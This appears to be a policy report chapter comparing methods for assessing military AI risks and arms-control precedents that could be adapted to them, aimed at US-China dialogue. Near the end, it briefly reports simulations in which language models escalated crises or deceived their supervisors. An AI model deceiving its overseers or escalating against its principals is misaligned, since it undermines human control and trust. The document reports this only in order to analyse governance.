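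The strongest evidence that rival states agree on a term would be a government using it to describe its own mistake in a real incident. States readily call a rival's weapons "reckless" or "out of control". A shared lexicon would have proved useful if a Chinese or American officer called the other side within minutes to report an "unintended engagement" by their own drone, and the officer who took the call knew what the term meant.

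## Can the risks of military AI be assessed by one method?

Two militaries that agree on what to call an error can still disagree about how likely it is and how much it matters. Of the several proposals for a shared risk-assessment method, some rank weapons, while others rank planned uses, software components or whole crises. Two sensible methods can also rank the same systems in opposite orders.

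Three systems show how this happens. The first is a gun that defends an air base by shooting down rockets and drones, and its crew can only switch it off. The second is a loitering munition like the Harpy, which selects which radar to attack without human input. The third is a targeting adviser, a decision-support system that recommends targets while officers decide whether to strike.

### Severity and probability

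The US military scores hazards by severity and likelihood under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Its four severity categories range from "catastrophic", which includes mishaps that could kill someone or cost $10 million, to "negligible", where nobody would miss a day's work and the loss would be under $100,000. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", with a further level for hazards that designers have eliminated. A matrix rates each combination of severity and probability as a High, Serious, Medium or Low risk. A catastrophic mishap is a High risk if it is likely to happen sometime in the life of the item, Serious if the chance is "remote", and Medium if it is improbable.

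The gun, the munition and the adviser could all contribute to someone's death, so all three belong in the catastrophic category. The standard puts an error that kills one person in the same category as one that brings down an airliner. Assessors can therefore rank the three systems only by probability, and they can read the probability levels in two ways. The standard describes a remote mishap as "unlikely, but possible". In the numerical bands that engineers have used with it, remote means between one in a million and one in a thousand. According to a briefing from NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee chose these numbers, and one in a million came from munitions work, where it seemed unattainable.

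Suppose the gun has a 2% chance of shooting down an airliner during its service life. An assessor using the verbal definitions could call this remote, which makes the risk Serious. An assessor using the numerical definitions would find that 2% is twenty times the limit for remote and rate the risk High.

The standard treats software differently. Its assessment "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", because engineers can hardly determine how often a particular program will fail and cannot infer this from the record of other programs. Instead, they combine severity with how much control the software has over the hardware to get an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the software needs. At index 1, the developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this, they must record the risk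 as High.

The gun and the munition would both be at index 1. The adviser would probably be at 2 or 3, depending on whether assessors think it supplies critical information or only influences the operator. This procedure suits AI better than the matrix does, because two states that could not agree on a failure rate might still agree on how much checking a weapon needs.

The 2012 text is still in force with amendments. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the September 2023 version as current. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the amendment added a definition of civilian harm and made reducing it a requirement that designers may have to meet, but does not mention a new severity category for it. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group has since found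 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would write a new edition if the Pentagon's standardisation council approved.

Even within one country, agencies adapt the scale. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a May 2026 supplement for one of its test centres, counts both Medium and Low risks in the standard as Low. The Pentagon's working group considered replacing the standard with a civilian one. It identified 31 candidates, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected that one partly because the two standards' matrices did not match.

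### Sorting weapons by type

The five-level ranking that Panwar began and Shanahan developed does not need a failure rate. Panwar's chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) classifies weapons by five features, most of which an assessor can look up.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Structure | Single platform, network or swarm |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, or still learning during use |
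| Target | Non-lethal, lethal, or specifically seeking people |
| Role | Offensive, or defensive only |
| Destructive power | Nuclear or non-nuclear |

These values allow 108 combinations. Panwar reduces them to ten classes of weapon, because one or two features often determine the level of risk. For instance, a fully autonomous weapon is a high risk unless it is purely defensive, in which case the risk is medium. A fully autonomous weapon that is nuclear, seeks out people or keeps learning in the field is an unacceptable risk, and nobody should build it. Decision-support systems make up two more classes, both ranked as less risky than any weapon. Those that suggest attack options are at level 4, which Panwar calls "trust requirements", and those for tasks such as logistics are at level 5, negligible risk.

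The munition is therefore at level 2 (high risk), the gun at level 3 (medium risk), and the adviser at level 4. The gun's crew can switch it off, but Panwar still counts it as fully autonomous, because people can rarely step in fast enough during a battle.

Panwar tried the ranking on more than 25 existing weapons, using public information and some assumptions. Panwar rated Israel's Iron Dome a medium risk and Turkey's Kargu-2 drone a high risk. The trial also shows how easily rival governments could apply the ranking differently, since even its inventor applied it unevenly. The rules put armed swarms at level 2, but Panwar's table puts an Israeli system labelled as a swarm at level 3.

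Shanahan has already changed the scheme. Panwar would ban fully autonomous weapons that seek out people. Shanahan's version keeps the top level for cases such as AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, while other autonomous weapons, "even those with lethal capabilities", would normally be high or medium risks. Shanahan also wants assessors to consider whether a weapon's effects are reversible, how urgent the need is, and what an army loses by not using it. These additions make the ranking fit real decisions better, but they also make two assessors less likely to reach the same answer. Shanahan thinks a universal framework that ignored a system's features and context would be neither feasible nor advisable.

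The ranking also assumes that militaries intend to obey the law of war, which rivals may refuse to believe of each other. Panwar therefore attributes the danger to malfunctions and unpredictable behaviour, not deliberate misuse. He leaves out terrorism and confrontations short of war, and argues that each would need a different method. For example, an armed swarm that an army could justify using in wartime may be very dangerous if terrorists get hold of the technology. The safeguards for each risk level have also not been written yet, so a government that accepted the ranking today would not know what it had agreed to do about a high-risk weapon.

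### How the two methods reverse the order

Suppose an army wants to rank its three systems by the number of civilians they are likely to kill by mistake in a war. For each system, it multiplies the number of uses by the chance of a fatal error per use and by the deaths per fatal error. The figures here are illustrative.

| System | Panwar's level | Uses | Chance of fatal error per use | Deaths per error | Expected deaths |
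|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition | 2 | 500 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Gun | 3 | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 3 |
| Adviser | 4 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 100 |

Panwar ranks the munition as the greatest risk, then the gun, then the adviser. Ranking them by expected deaths puts the adviser first, because the army uses it so often, followed by the munition and the gun. Panwar ranks the adviser low because an officer decides whether to act on its recommendation, which is reasonable for any single strike. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) warns that decision support may greatly increase civilian deaths and still escape regulation, because people remain formally in charge.

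The second order, however, depends on how often officers catch the adviser's mistakes. Suppose one in 50 of its recommendations is wrong, and officers miss one in 20 of the wrong ones. This gives the table's error rate of one in 1,000. If the officers are more careful and miss only one in 200, the rate falls to one in 10,000 and the expected deaths to 10, so the munition becomes the most dangerous of the three. If they are exhausted and miss half, the adviser's expected deaths rise to 1,000. The software is the same in every case, so an army that tested only the software could not tell which of these numbers to use.

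The gun's rank is also uncertain. If its true error rate is one in 1,000, its expected deaths rise from 3 to 30, more than the munition's. If each of the three error rates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the ranges overlap so much that the army cannot be sure of any part of the ranking.

### Putting weak evidence into the score

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues (2025) try to make the state of the evidence part of the assessment. They adapt a framework from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, that divides risk into four parts. For the munition, the hazard includes its warhead, its autonomy and the length of its flight. Exposure means the people and things within reach, such as families living near the radar. Vulnerability covers what makes them easier to harm, such as being unable to leave or depending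 on a nearby power station. Response covers protections such as a time limit, a remote off switch or a ban on entering certain areas. Assessors also consider how the parts interact, since one failure can set off others.

They then place the result in a matrix with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, which gives a risk rating of negligible, low, high or extreme. If they have little evidence for a likelihood, they treat it as higher. A mistaken attack with a likelihood below 20% and little evidence can then count as much as one with a likelihood of 20 to 40% and strong evidence. This rule gives an army a reason to test its weapons, because better evidence can lower the score, but also a reason to overstate how good its evidence is.

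The published matrix, which Blanchard and colleagues offer only as a starting point, would need finer likelihood bands for weapons. Its lowest band runs from zero to 20%, so a chance of one in a million falls in the same band as a chance of one in six. A factor-of-ten error in the gun's 2% may therefore not change its rating. The matrix also does not specify whether the likelihood refers to one launch or a whole war. For the munition in the example, the chance of a fatal error is 1% per launch but over 99% across 500 launches. If assessors rate four deaths as "serious" harm, the second-highest level, the risk is negligible per launch and extreme for the war, so two states could agree on every fact about the munition and still rate it at opposite ends of the scale.

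States could easily fix both problems by agreeing on narrower bands and a common unit, such as 1,000 uses. A harder problem is that the score describes a particular use of a weapon, because exposure depends on where an army fights. This is more realistic than Panwar's ranking, in which the munition has the same level over a desert as over a port. But an army would have to redo the assessment for each kind of mission, and could hardly share the results without revealing its plans.

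Blanchard and colleagues also ask how much risk a community is willing to take, which they call its risk appetite. They suggest a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × P) ÷ (C × S)

I stands for how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and P is the general weight of that principle. C is how much the weapon would help a competing interest, such as national security, and S is the general weight of that interest. A high result favours protecting the principle.

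Suppose two states both rate the interference at 4 and give the principle and national security equal weight. A state at peace might rate the munition's contribution to its security at 2, which gives a result of 2. A state under invasion might rate it at 16, which gives a result of one quarter. The first state then has grounds to forbid the weapon and the second has grounds to use it, even though they agree about its dangers. Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers in the formula because people could see them as arbitrary. They want a forum of governments and other interested groups to decide how much risk is tolerable, though they admit it is hard to say who would belong to a global community for this purpose.

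### Ranking crises or components

Between rivals, the greatest danger may be that an error starts a crisis. Sisson therefore uses three methods to rank the possible causes of a crisis, which include technical failures and governments' own decisions to use AI provocatively. The first multiplies probability by seriousness. The second counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis. The third is based on how soon the technology will be ready for military use, so that governments can deal with the nearest dangers first.

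Sisson points out that no method of estimating the probabilities is widely accepted, that experts cannot foresee every scenario, and that forecasts of readiness need constant updating. Scenario counts also depend on how finely experts divide the cases. One team might list "a drone crosses the border" once, while another might list it three times, for bad weather, jamming and faulty maps. Readiness doesn't help assess the three systems in the example, because armies already use all of them.

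Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, proposes a hybrid. Governments would start with the systems closest to deployment and keep watching less mature ones, in case a technology that seems distant suddenly comes into use. This would work for setting an agenda for talks, but the agenda would include all three systems at once, and diplomats would still have to decide which to discuss first.

Conn and colleagues instead assess individual capabilities, such as navigation or facial recognition. A public international database would list each capability, its uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Each weapon's developers would keep a second, mostly secret record, with eleven fields covering the capability from design through testing and training to deployment.

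In their example, an army can use facial recognition to identify friendly soldiers or to choose whom to shoot. The public entry would list the danger of attacking the wrong person if nobody verifies the match. The record for a particular weapon would cover harder questions, such as whether the system can recognise that a person is wounded or surrendering.

States could contribute to the public database without revealing which of their weapons has a capability, and the approach avoids the dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon. If the munition and the adviser share a weakness, such as confusing civilian radars with military ones, states could record it once. But much of the danger comes from combining capabilities, such as adding facial recognition to a drone that can navigate a city on its own, and the analysis of those combinations would be in the secret records. The approach also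 produces an unranked list of concerns, so governments would need some other way to decide which weapons to restrict.

Puscas's UNIDIR taxonomy has a different use, which is to check that an assessment has not missed something. Its six headings, which Puscas deliberately does not rank, are safety failures, cyberattacks, poor interaction between people and machines, miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. An assessor using them would notice that the adviser's main weakness may be officers who trust it too much, and that Panwar's ranking excludes cyber weapons and the spread of technology to terrorists.

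### Scarce data and self-scoring

Every method that uses probabilities needs records of failures. Sun thinks the probabilities cannot yet be calculated, because there is too little data on how military AI fails in real use. Testing can fill only part of the gap. If a system makes no errors in n realistic trials, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the gun errs less than once in 10,000 uses, the army would need about 30,000 trials without an error. It could run most of them in simulation, but would then have to show that the simulation resembles war.

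Governments may soon collect more data on military AI incidents. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, 2026) describes a "first-of-its-kind" Pentagon reporting programme in a House subcommittee's draft of the annual defence bill. According to Brown's summary of the definitions, an incident would include any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, or operates outside its approved limits. These records would be valuable, but the military can calculate an error rate from them only if it also records how often it used the system. Comparing incident counts between armies could also mislead, because a careful army that reports every near miss could look more dangerous than a careless one that reports none.

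Even with good data, each state would score its own weapons. Panwar accepts that only the developer or user of a system knows its true level of risk, because outsiders often can't observe how autonomous it is and a software setting can change that. For example, Panwar rated the Kargu-2 a high risk based on a UN report that it had hunted fighters autonomously in Libya in 2020. Other reports, later refuted, said it could recognise faces and hunt particular people. That capability alone would have raised its rating to unacceptable, the level at which Panwar wants a ban.

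The companies that sell these systems also have an interest in good scores. Richard reports that panellists at the UN webinar on terminology worried that the companies building AI systems increasingly drive the verification of those systems. Independent experts do not always confirm the companies' figures, and the companies are not obliged to consider the law of war in their evaluations.

### How much risk is acceptable?

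Even with a perfect ranking of risks, a government would still have to decide which ones to accept. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". An official therefore sets the threshold, and a higher level of risk mainly changes which official has to decide. The Pentagon also has an AI-specific guide, Tradewind AI's *DAGR*, but it contains recommended practices, not binding limits.

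The webinar's panellists disagreed about whether militaries need new thresholds. One view was that existing safety standards provide the thresholds, and that an AI system that cannot meet those standards is unsuitable for the task. Others thought new thresholds still had to be worked out, based on the engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

The first view is persuasive for the gun, since armies already have standards for weapons that fire by themselves. It is harder to apply to an adviser that produces thousands of recommendations, because there may be no older machine to compare it with. Under the principle in the second view, developers keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. That burden is mostly money and delay in peacetime, but in war, soldiers waiting for the gun could die during an extra month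 of testing. Two honest governments could therefore stop at very different points.

States may also count different harms. Shanahan explains that American commanders weigh "risk to force", meaning the danger to their own and allied troops if they use a weapon or do without it. A neighbouring state would care more about the danger to its civilians. No risk threshold would override the absolute duties under the law of war.

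### Sharing a procedure instead of scores

Supporters of a common method can answer many of these objections by proposing a more limited agreement. As with tests, states could agree on the steps, units and evidence for an assessment without having to share or agree on the scores. Kahl's proposed exchange of testing principles would be a start. States could also adapt the software rule in MIL-STD-882E and agree on a minimum amount of checking for each degree of machine control.

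Another candidate is system-theoretic process analysis. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a Pentagon-sponsored webinar, recommends it for evaluating AI systems. The method has four steps, and none requires estimating a probability. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as an attack on a civilian ship. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, identify the commands that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. For the adviser, one unsafe command would be an officer approving a strike based on old data. American and Chinese engineers could practise the method together on an invented system without disclosing anything about a real one.

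Panwar suggests that states start with the lowest-risk systems, where they have the least to lose, and work upwards. They would probably agree quickly that logistics software needs little international attention. Agreeing on this would save time but would not show whether they can agree about weapons.

A government can still follow an agreed procedure badly or ignore the result, but the procedure lets other governments ask better questions. If a state announced that its munition was safe, they could ask how many trials it had run, in what terrain, and whether it had tested the crews as well as the software.

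Two states could test whether they would rank the risks of military AI systems similarly. Organisers would write files on 30 fictional systems, each with a description, test results and a planned use. Several American and several Chinese teams would then rank the systems separately by the same procedure. Thirty systems make 435 pairs, and two teams that ranked at random would agree about which system is riskier in roughly half of them. The organisers would compare how often American teams agree with Chinese teams and how often teams from the same country agree. If teams agreed on 83% of pairs across countries and 85% within them, nationality would hardly matter. If they agreed on 60% across countries and 85% within them, the two countries would be applying different values or doctrines despite the common procedure. If even teams from the same country agreed on only 60%, the method would be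 too vague.

A second round could test for national bias. The organisers would give the teams the same kinds of files, but label some weapons American and others Chinese, and swap the labels for half of the teams. If officers rated a weapon as safer when it was labelled as their own country's, governments would have good reason to distrust each other's scores.

The exercise would show whether the teams agree, but they could all agree and still be wrong. To check this, the organisers could include disguised files on older weapons whose failures are now public, and see whether the teams ranked the ones that went wrong most often near the top. The organisers would need the number of uses as well as accidents, and at least one military would have to release both.

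## Which arms-control precedents could be adapted?

The most useful models for military AI tend to be modest agreements that regulated how armed forces behaved without restricting their weapons. Two states that disagree about how risky a weapon is may still agree on how close it can come to the other's ships. Older arms-control agreements include rules like this, as well as bans, quotas and inspections. All of them depended on one side being able to observe or measure something about the other. Software offers much less to observe, which makes restrictions on the weapons themselves harder to adapt.

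### When weapons look like civilian technology

States have agreed to limit many weapons, even though nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some limits are easier to agree on than others, using two factors. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two look alike, other states need closer inspections to detect cheating. The second is integration, or how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more inspectors learn about things the treaty doesn't cover. For example, inspectors visiting a civilian drone factory could learn how the country makes its military drones and which buildings to bomb in a war.

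Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies in this way, some more than once because they had changed over time. The table shows some of their cases and what states agreed on.

| | Inspectors would learn little else | Inspectors would learn much else |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various checks | Warships, tanks, combat aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
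| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Satellites since 1970, cyber weapons, drones since 2006: no agreements |

Long-range rockets became easier to limit by agreement over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans asked for extensive inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Some scholars give more of the credit for the agreement to better spy satellites.

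Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the two countries discussed a ban in 1978, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could expose sensitive information about American satellites.

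Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to belong in the bottom right corner of the table, which they call the "dead zone", and think attempts to control it will face insurmountable problems. Their evidence about AI is weaker than this suggests. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, because states had little to gain from limiting them, but much military AI is of this kind. They also have only five cases in the dead zone. One is biological weapons, which states banned, though without inspections. Another is the motor vehicle, and there may be no treaty on lorries only because nobody wanted one. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for CNAS, compared AI to the internal combustion engine.

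Still, the obstacle is real, and Colin Kahl, in his reply to Sisson, argues that AI presents it in two ways. Military and civilian networks may use the same software, and a drone that runs it looks like one that doesn't. The difference between a weapon that acts alone and one that waits for a person can also be a hard-to-detect difference in code. If inspectors counted 400 loitering munitions in a warehouse, they would not know how many could attack without approval, and the army could change that number the same night with a software update.

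Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for such technologies, states should try to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, though states could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the clearest example of managing behaviour. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the two countries negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs handled it as a practical matter and kept it away from political attention.

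Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. Ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance, and ships manoeuvring near each other must use accepted international signals. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either navy.

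The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement has no inspectors. Each navy could see what the other's ships did, pass on complaints through naval attachés, and raise them at a yearly meeting. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that also forbade mock attacks on non-military ships. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman had an interest in saying so and did not prove that the agreement was the cause. But US–Soviet relations were poor in the early 1980s, so goodwill is an unlikely explanation. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records that eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow.

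Most of these rules would work just as well for uncrewed boats. The main change would be to replace words that rely on a captain's judgement with numbers that programmers can use. If "a safe distance" became 500 metres, an uncrewed boat travelling at 30 knots could cover it in about 32 seconds, leaving the other crew very little time to decide whether they are under attack. At two kilometres, they would have more than two minutes. Navies could also agree on a light or radio signal to show that a boat has no crew.

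Responsibility would be harder to adapt. A navy can discipline a captain who comes too close, but if 200 boats run the same faulty software, they may all make the same mistake. At the yearly meeting, each side would have to ask whether the other had corrected its software, and could check the answer only by watching how the boats behaved afterwards.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* revisits Horowitz and Scharre's idea of an autonomous incidents agreement, presenting it as a forum for sharing information about military systems "with machine-learning attributes". This wording would reintroduce a problem that Horowitz and Scharre's version avoided, because sailors cannot see whether a boat uses machine learning. A rule for all uncrewed boats would be easier to apply.

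*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends that the United States and China set up a standing forum that draws on lessons from their 1998 agreement on maritime consultation. The paper finds that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see some value in taking part.

Rules of conduct do not stop a government that is willing to break them. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down. The drone's camera recorded the encounter, so the Americans could easily show what had happened. But commanders may be more willing to harass a drone than a crewed aircraft, because no pilot on the other side is at risk.

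### The Vienna Document and Miotto's proposal

The Vienna Document is the current form of Europe's 1990 agreement to exchange military data every year. It covers land and air activity across most of Europe and Central Asia, and is politically binding on the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The data cover troops, major weapons, deployment plans and budgets. Members also give notice of large exercises and invite observers to some of them. According to the OSCE, each state must accept up to three inspections of its military sites a year, though it can keep some sensitive areas closed. Members carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year from 1992 to 2012, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*.

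Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, wants states to adapt seven parts of the document to military AI.

| Existing practice | Version for military AI |
|---|---|
| Exchange defence plans | Include AI-equipped weapons, related doctrines, budgets and research spending |
| Discuss those plans | Raise them at seminars of senior officers, officials and academics |
| Explain hazardous military incidents | Use named contacts to explain incidents that involve AI |
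| Discuss those incidents | Examine the technical failures and ways to prevent escalation |
| Share data through a common network | Build a record of each incident's location, weapon type and nature |
| Demonstrate new types of major weapons | Show other states new AI-equipped weapons |
| Discuss the demonstrations | Raise concerns about present and future deployments |

Miotto would apply these measures to hardware because states are unlikely to open their software to rivals, and experts cannot yet verify it reliably. When a neighbour sends an AI-guided surveillance drone to the border, a government may care more about why the drone is there than about how well its navigation works. Miotto also points out that OSCE members agreed on 16 voluntary measures for cyber security between 2013 and 2016, which shows they can cooperate on software without inspecting it.

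The two items on incidents look the most practical, since a state could ask about a drone that crossed its border whether or not AI was involved. Exchanging budgets is less promising because a state that buys a tank with AI navigation could report the whole tank as AI spending, only the software, or nothing. Demonstrations would show only what the host wanted to reveal. Miotto's example is an armoured vehicle that plans its own route, but foreign officers who watched it drive around a field would learn nothing about how it selected targets.

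Miotto leaves out the rules on observing exercises because states would find them too intrusive. Graef (2025), writing about the war in Ukraine, thinks the OSCE should reassess notice and observation of exercises because drones and long-range strikes pose new challenges. One option would be to require notice of any exercise with more than, say, 500 drones, whatever software they ran. Observers could count the drones, at least roughly, without inspecting the software.

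The Vienna Document itself is working poorly. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) explains that members normally update it every five years, but Russia has prevented this since 2016. Germany and 33 other states proposed a modernised version in 2019, which Russia rejected. Russia suspended its participation in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and withdrew permanently that March, after invading Ukraine. In the weeks before the invasion, Ukraine had used the document to ask about Russian troops gathering near its border, but received no answer. The Arms Control Association reported that by early 2023 Russia was also refusing to provide its yearly data.

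Russia's silence gave some warning, but the document provided no way to compel a reply. Other members still use the document widely, including for bilateral visits. Miotto accepts that members will probably not amend it soon and proposes voluntary measures instead. These could start among states that already have good relations, although those states need them least.

### Nuclear inspections

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. They could keep civilian reactors if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody was diverting material to make a bomb. The same plants can produce fuel for a power station and material for a weapon, so other states could not rely on satellites alone.

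Vaynman and Volpe think governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are isolated from most other military activity, so an inspector who counts fuel rods learns little about a country's tanks. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

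The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, far fewer than American officials feared in the early 1960s. An Iranian opposition group, not the treaty's inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency cannot punish anyone, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains. It reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran agreed to limits and closer inspections in 2015, but the United States left that deal in 2018.

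Nuclear inspectors depend on scarce materials that they can weigh, such as plutonium. Software is harder to track because a state can copy a targeting program as often as it likes and hide the copies on ordinary computers. A National Institute for Public Policy paper (2026) critical of applying arms control to AI calls it a "category error" to verify AI by counting and capping it like a class of weapons. That objection is largely right for software. Computer chips are scarcer and easier to count, but the same chip can run both military and civilian programs.

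The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rewards may be easier to copy than its inspections. The IAEA helps members with peaceful nuclear technology, which gives states a reason to join. States that agreed on rules for military AI could similarly offer each other access to testing ranges or training for the engineers who check weapons.

### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

Many chemicals have both military and civilian uses. Armies used phosgene to kill soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans chemicals by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and holds only types and amounts that fit that use. Three lists set the level of control for particular chemicals. Phosgene is on the least strict list, and member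 states must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared sites. A member state can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The accused state cannot refuse, and the inspection may begin 12 hours after notice. No member state requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

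By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and Russia protected it from action by the Security Council. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. The United States has since concluded that Russian forces used chemical weapons in Ukraine, though the OPCW said the evidence it had received was insufficient. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council.

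Drafters could apply the same legal technique to software. A treaty could forbid armies from using facial recognition to select people for autonomous attack, while allowing them to use it to identify their own soldiers. The treaty would not need to define AI or name any program, so it would be less likely to fail to cover a new kind of software. Experts could keep a separate list of functions that need special care and update it without renegotiating the treaty.

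The method of checking would not transfer as well. The amount of a chemical is evidence of its purpose, since a laboratory that needs a few grams of a nerve agent for research has no reason to hold tonnes of it. The number of copies of a program is not a similar guide, because one copy can serve a thousand drones and may be lawful in one drone and forbidden in another.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans work on biological agents for weapons purposes but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its true scale from defectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed verification system. Wasil and colleagues attribute this both to fears that it would miss secret weapons work and to concerns about proprietary information,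 the same two problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

### What recent comparisons recommend

Wasil and colleagues compared the nuclear, chemical and biological agreements with the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals and with a voluntary export-control arrangement. They consider advanced AI generally, not only weapons. They conclude that verification is essential, that agreements must adapt quickly to new technology, and that states will accept more intrusion when they see a greater danger. They also recommend giving leading AI powers extra weight without excluding other regions, much as the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology.

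The study's cases show that verification is not enough. Inspectors confirmed violations in Syria, but a Security Council veto still prevented a strong response. The study also covers only agreements that limit weapons, materials or trade. Had it included the Incidents at Sea Agreement, it might have found that states can do without inspectors when they can see violations for themselves.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, draw mainly on nuclear experience in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. One of their examples comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles had an identical first stage (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*). Inspectors told them apart by measuring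 neutrons from their warheads, which experts on both sides could check against an objective standard.

Nobody has an equivalent test for what an AI model will do in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want AI researchers to develop one with arms-control specialists, and to study whether limits on computing power would reduce the risks of military AI in particular. They acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because governments led the development of those weapons, which require large physical plants and changed over decades. They also think it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures could come first.

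The case for involving AI researchers is strong, but Fujimoto and Benz go too far when they argue that nobody could realistically enforce an arms-control agreement if states used current models to make decisions. They base this on simulations in which now-outdated language models sometimes escalated crises or deceived their supervisors. A treaty can hold a state responsible for what its forces do, whatever advice its leaders received. For example, if an uncrewed boat rams a destroyer, the destroyer's navy can hold the state that sent the boat responsible without knowing how the model reached its decision.

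The nuclear treaties that Fujimoto and Benz treat as a model have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended the treaty in 2023, although both countries then said they would keep to its numerical limits. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are seeking to upgrade their arsenals. Any AI agreement that depended on regular access to a rival's military sites could fail in the same way when its members most needed reassurance.

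### Could inspectors check software after all?

The best counter-argument is that inspectors may not need to understand all of a weapon's software. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls a total ban on military AI unworkable but argues that states could ban some uses if the limits were clear and verifiable. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes limited inspections to confirm that AI cannot control certain functions, such as the use of force. For a loitering munition, inspectors might examine only the connection between its targeting computer and warhead, to check that the warhead cannot arm without a signal from a person.

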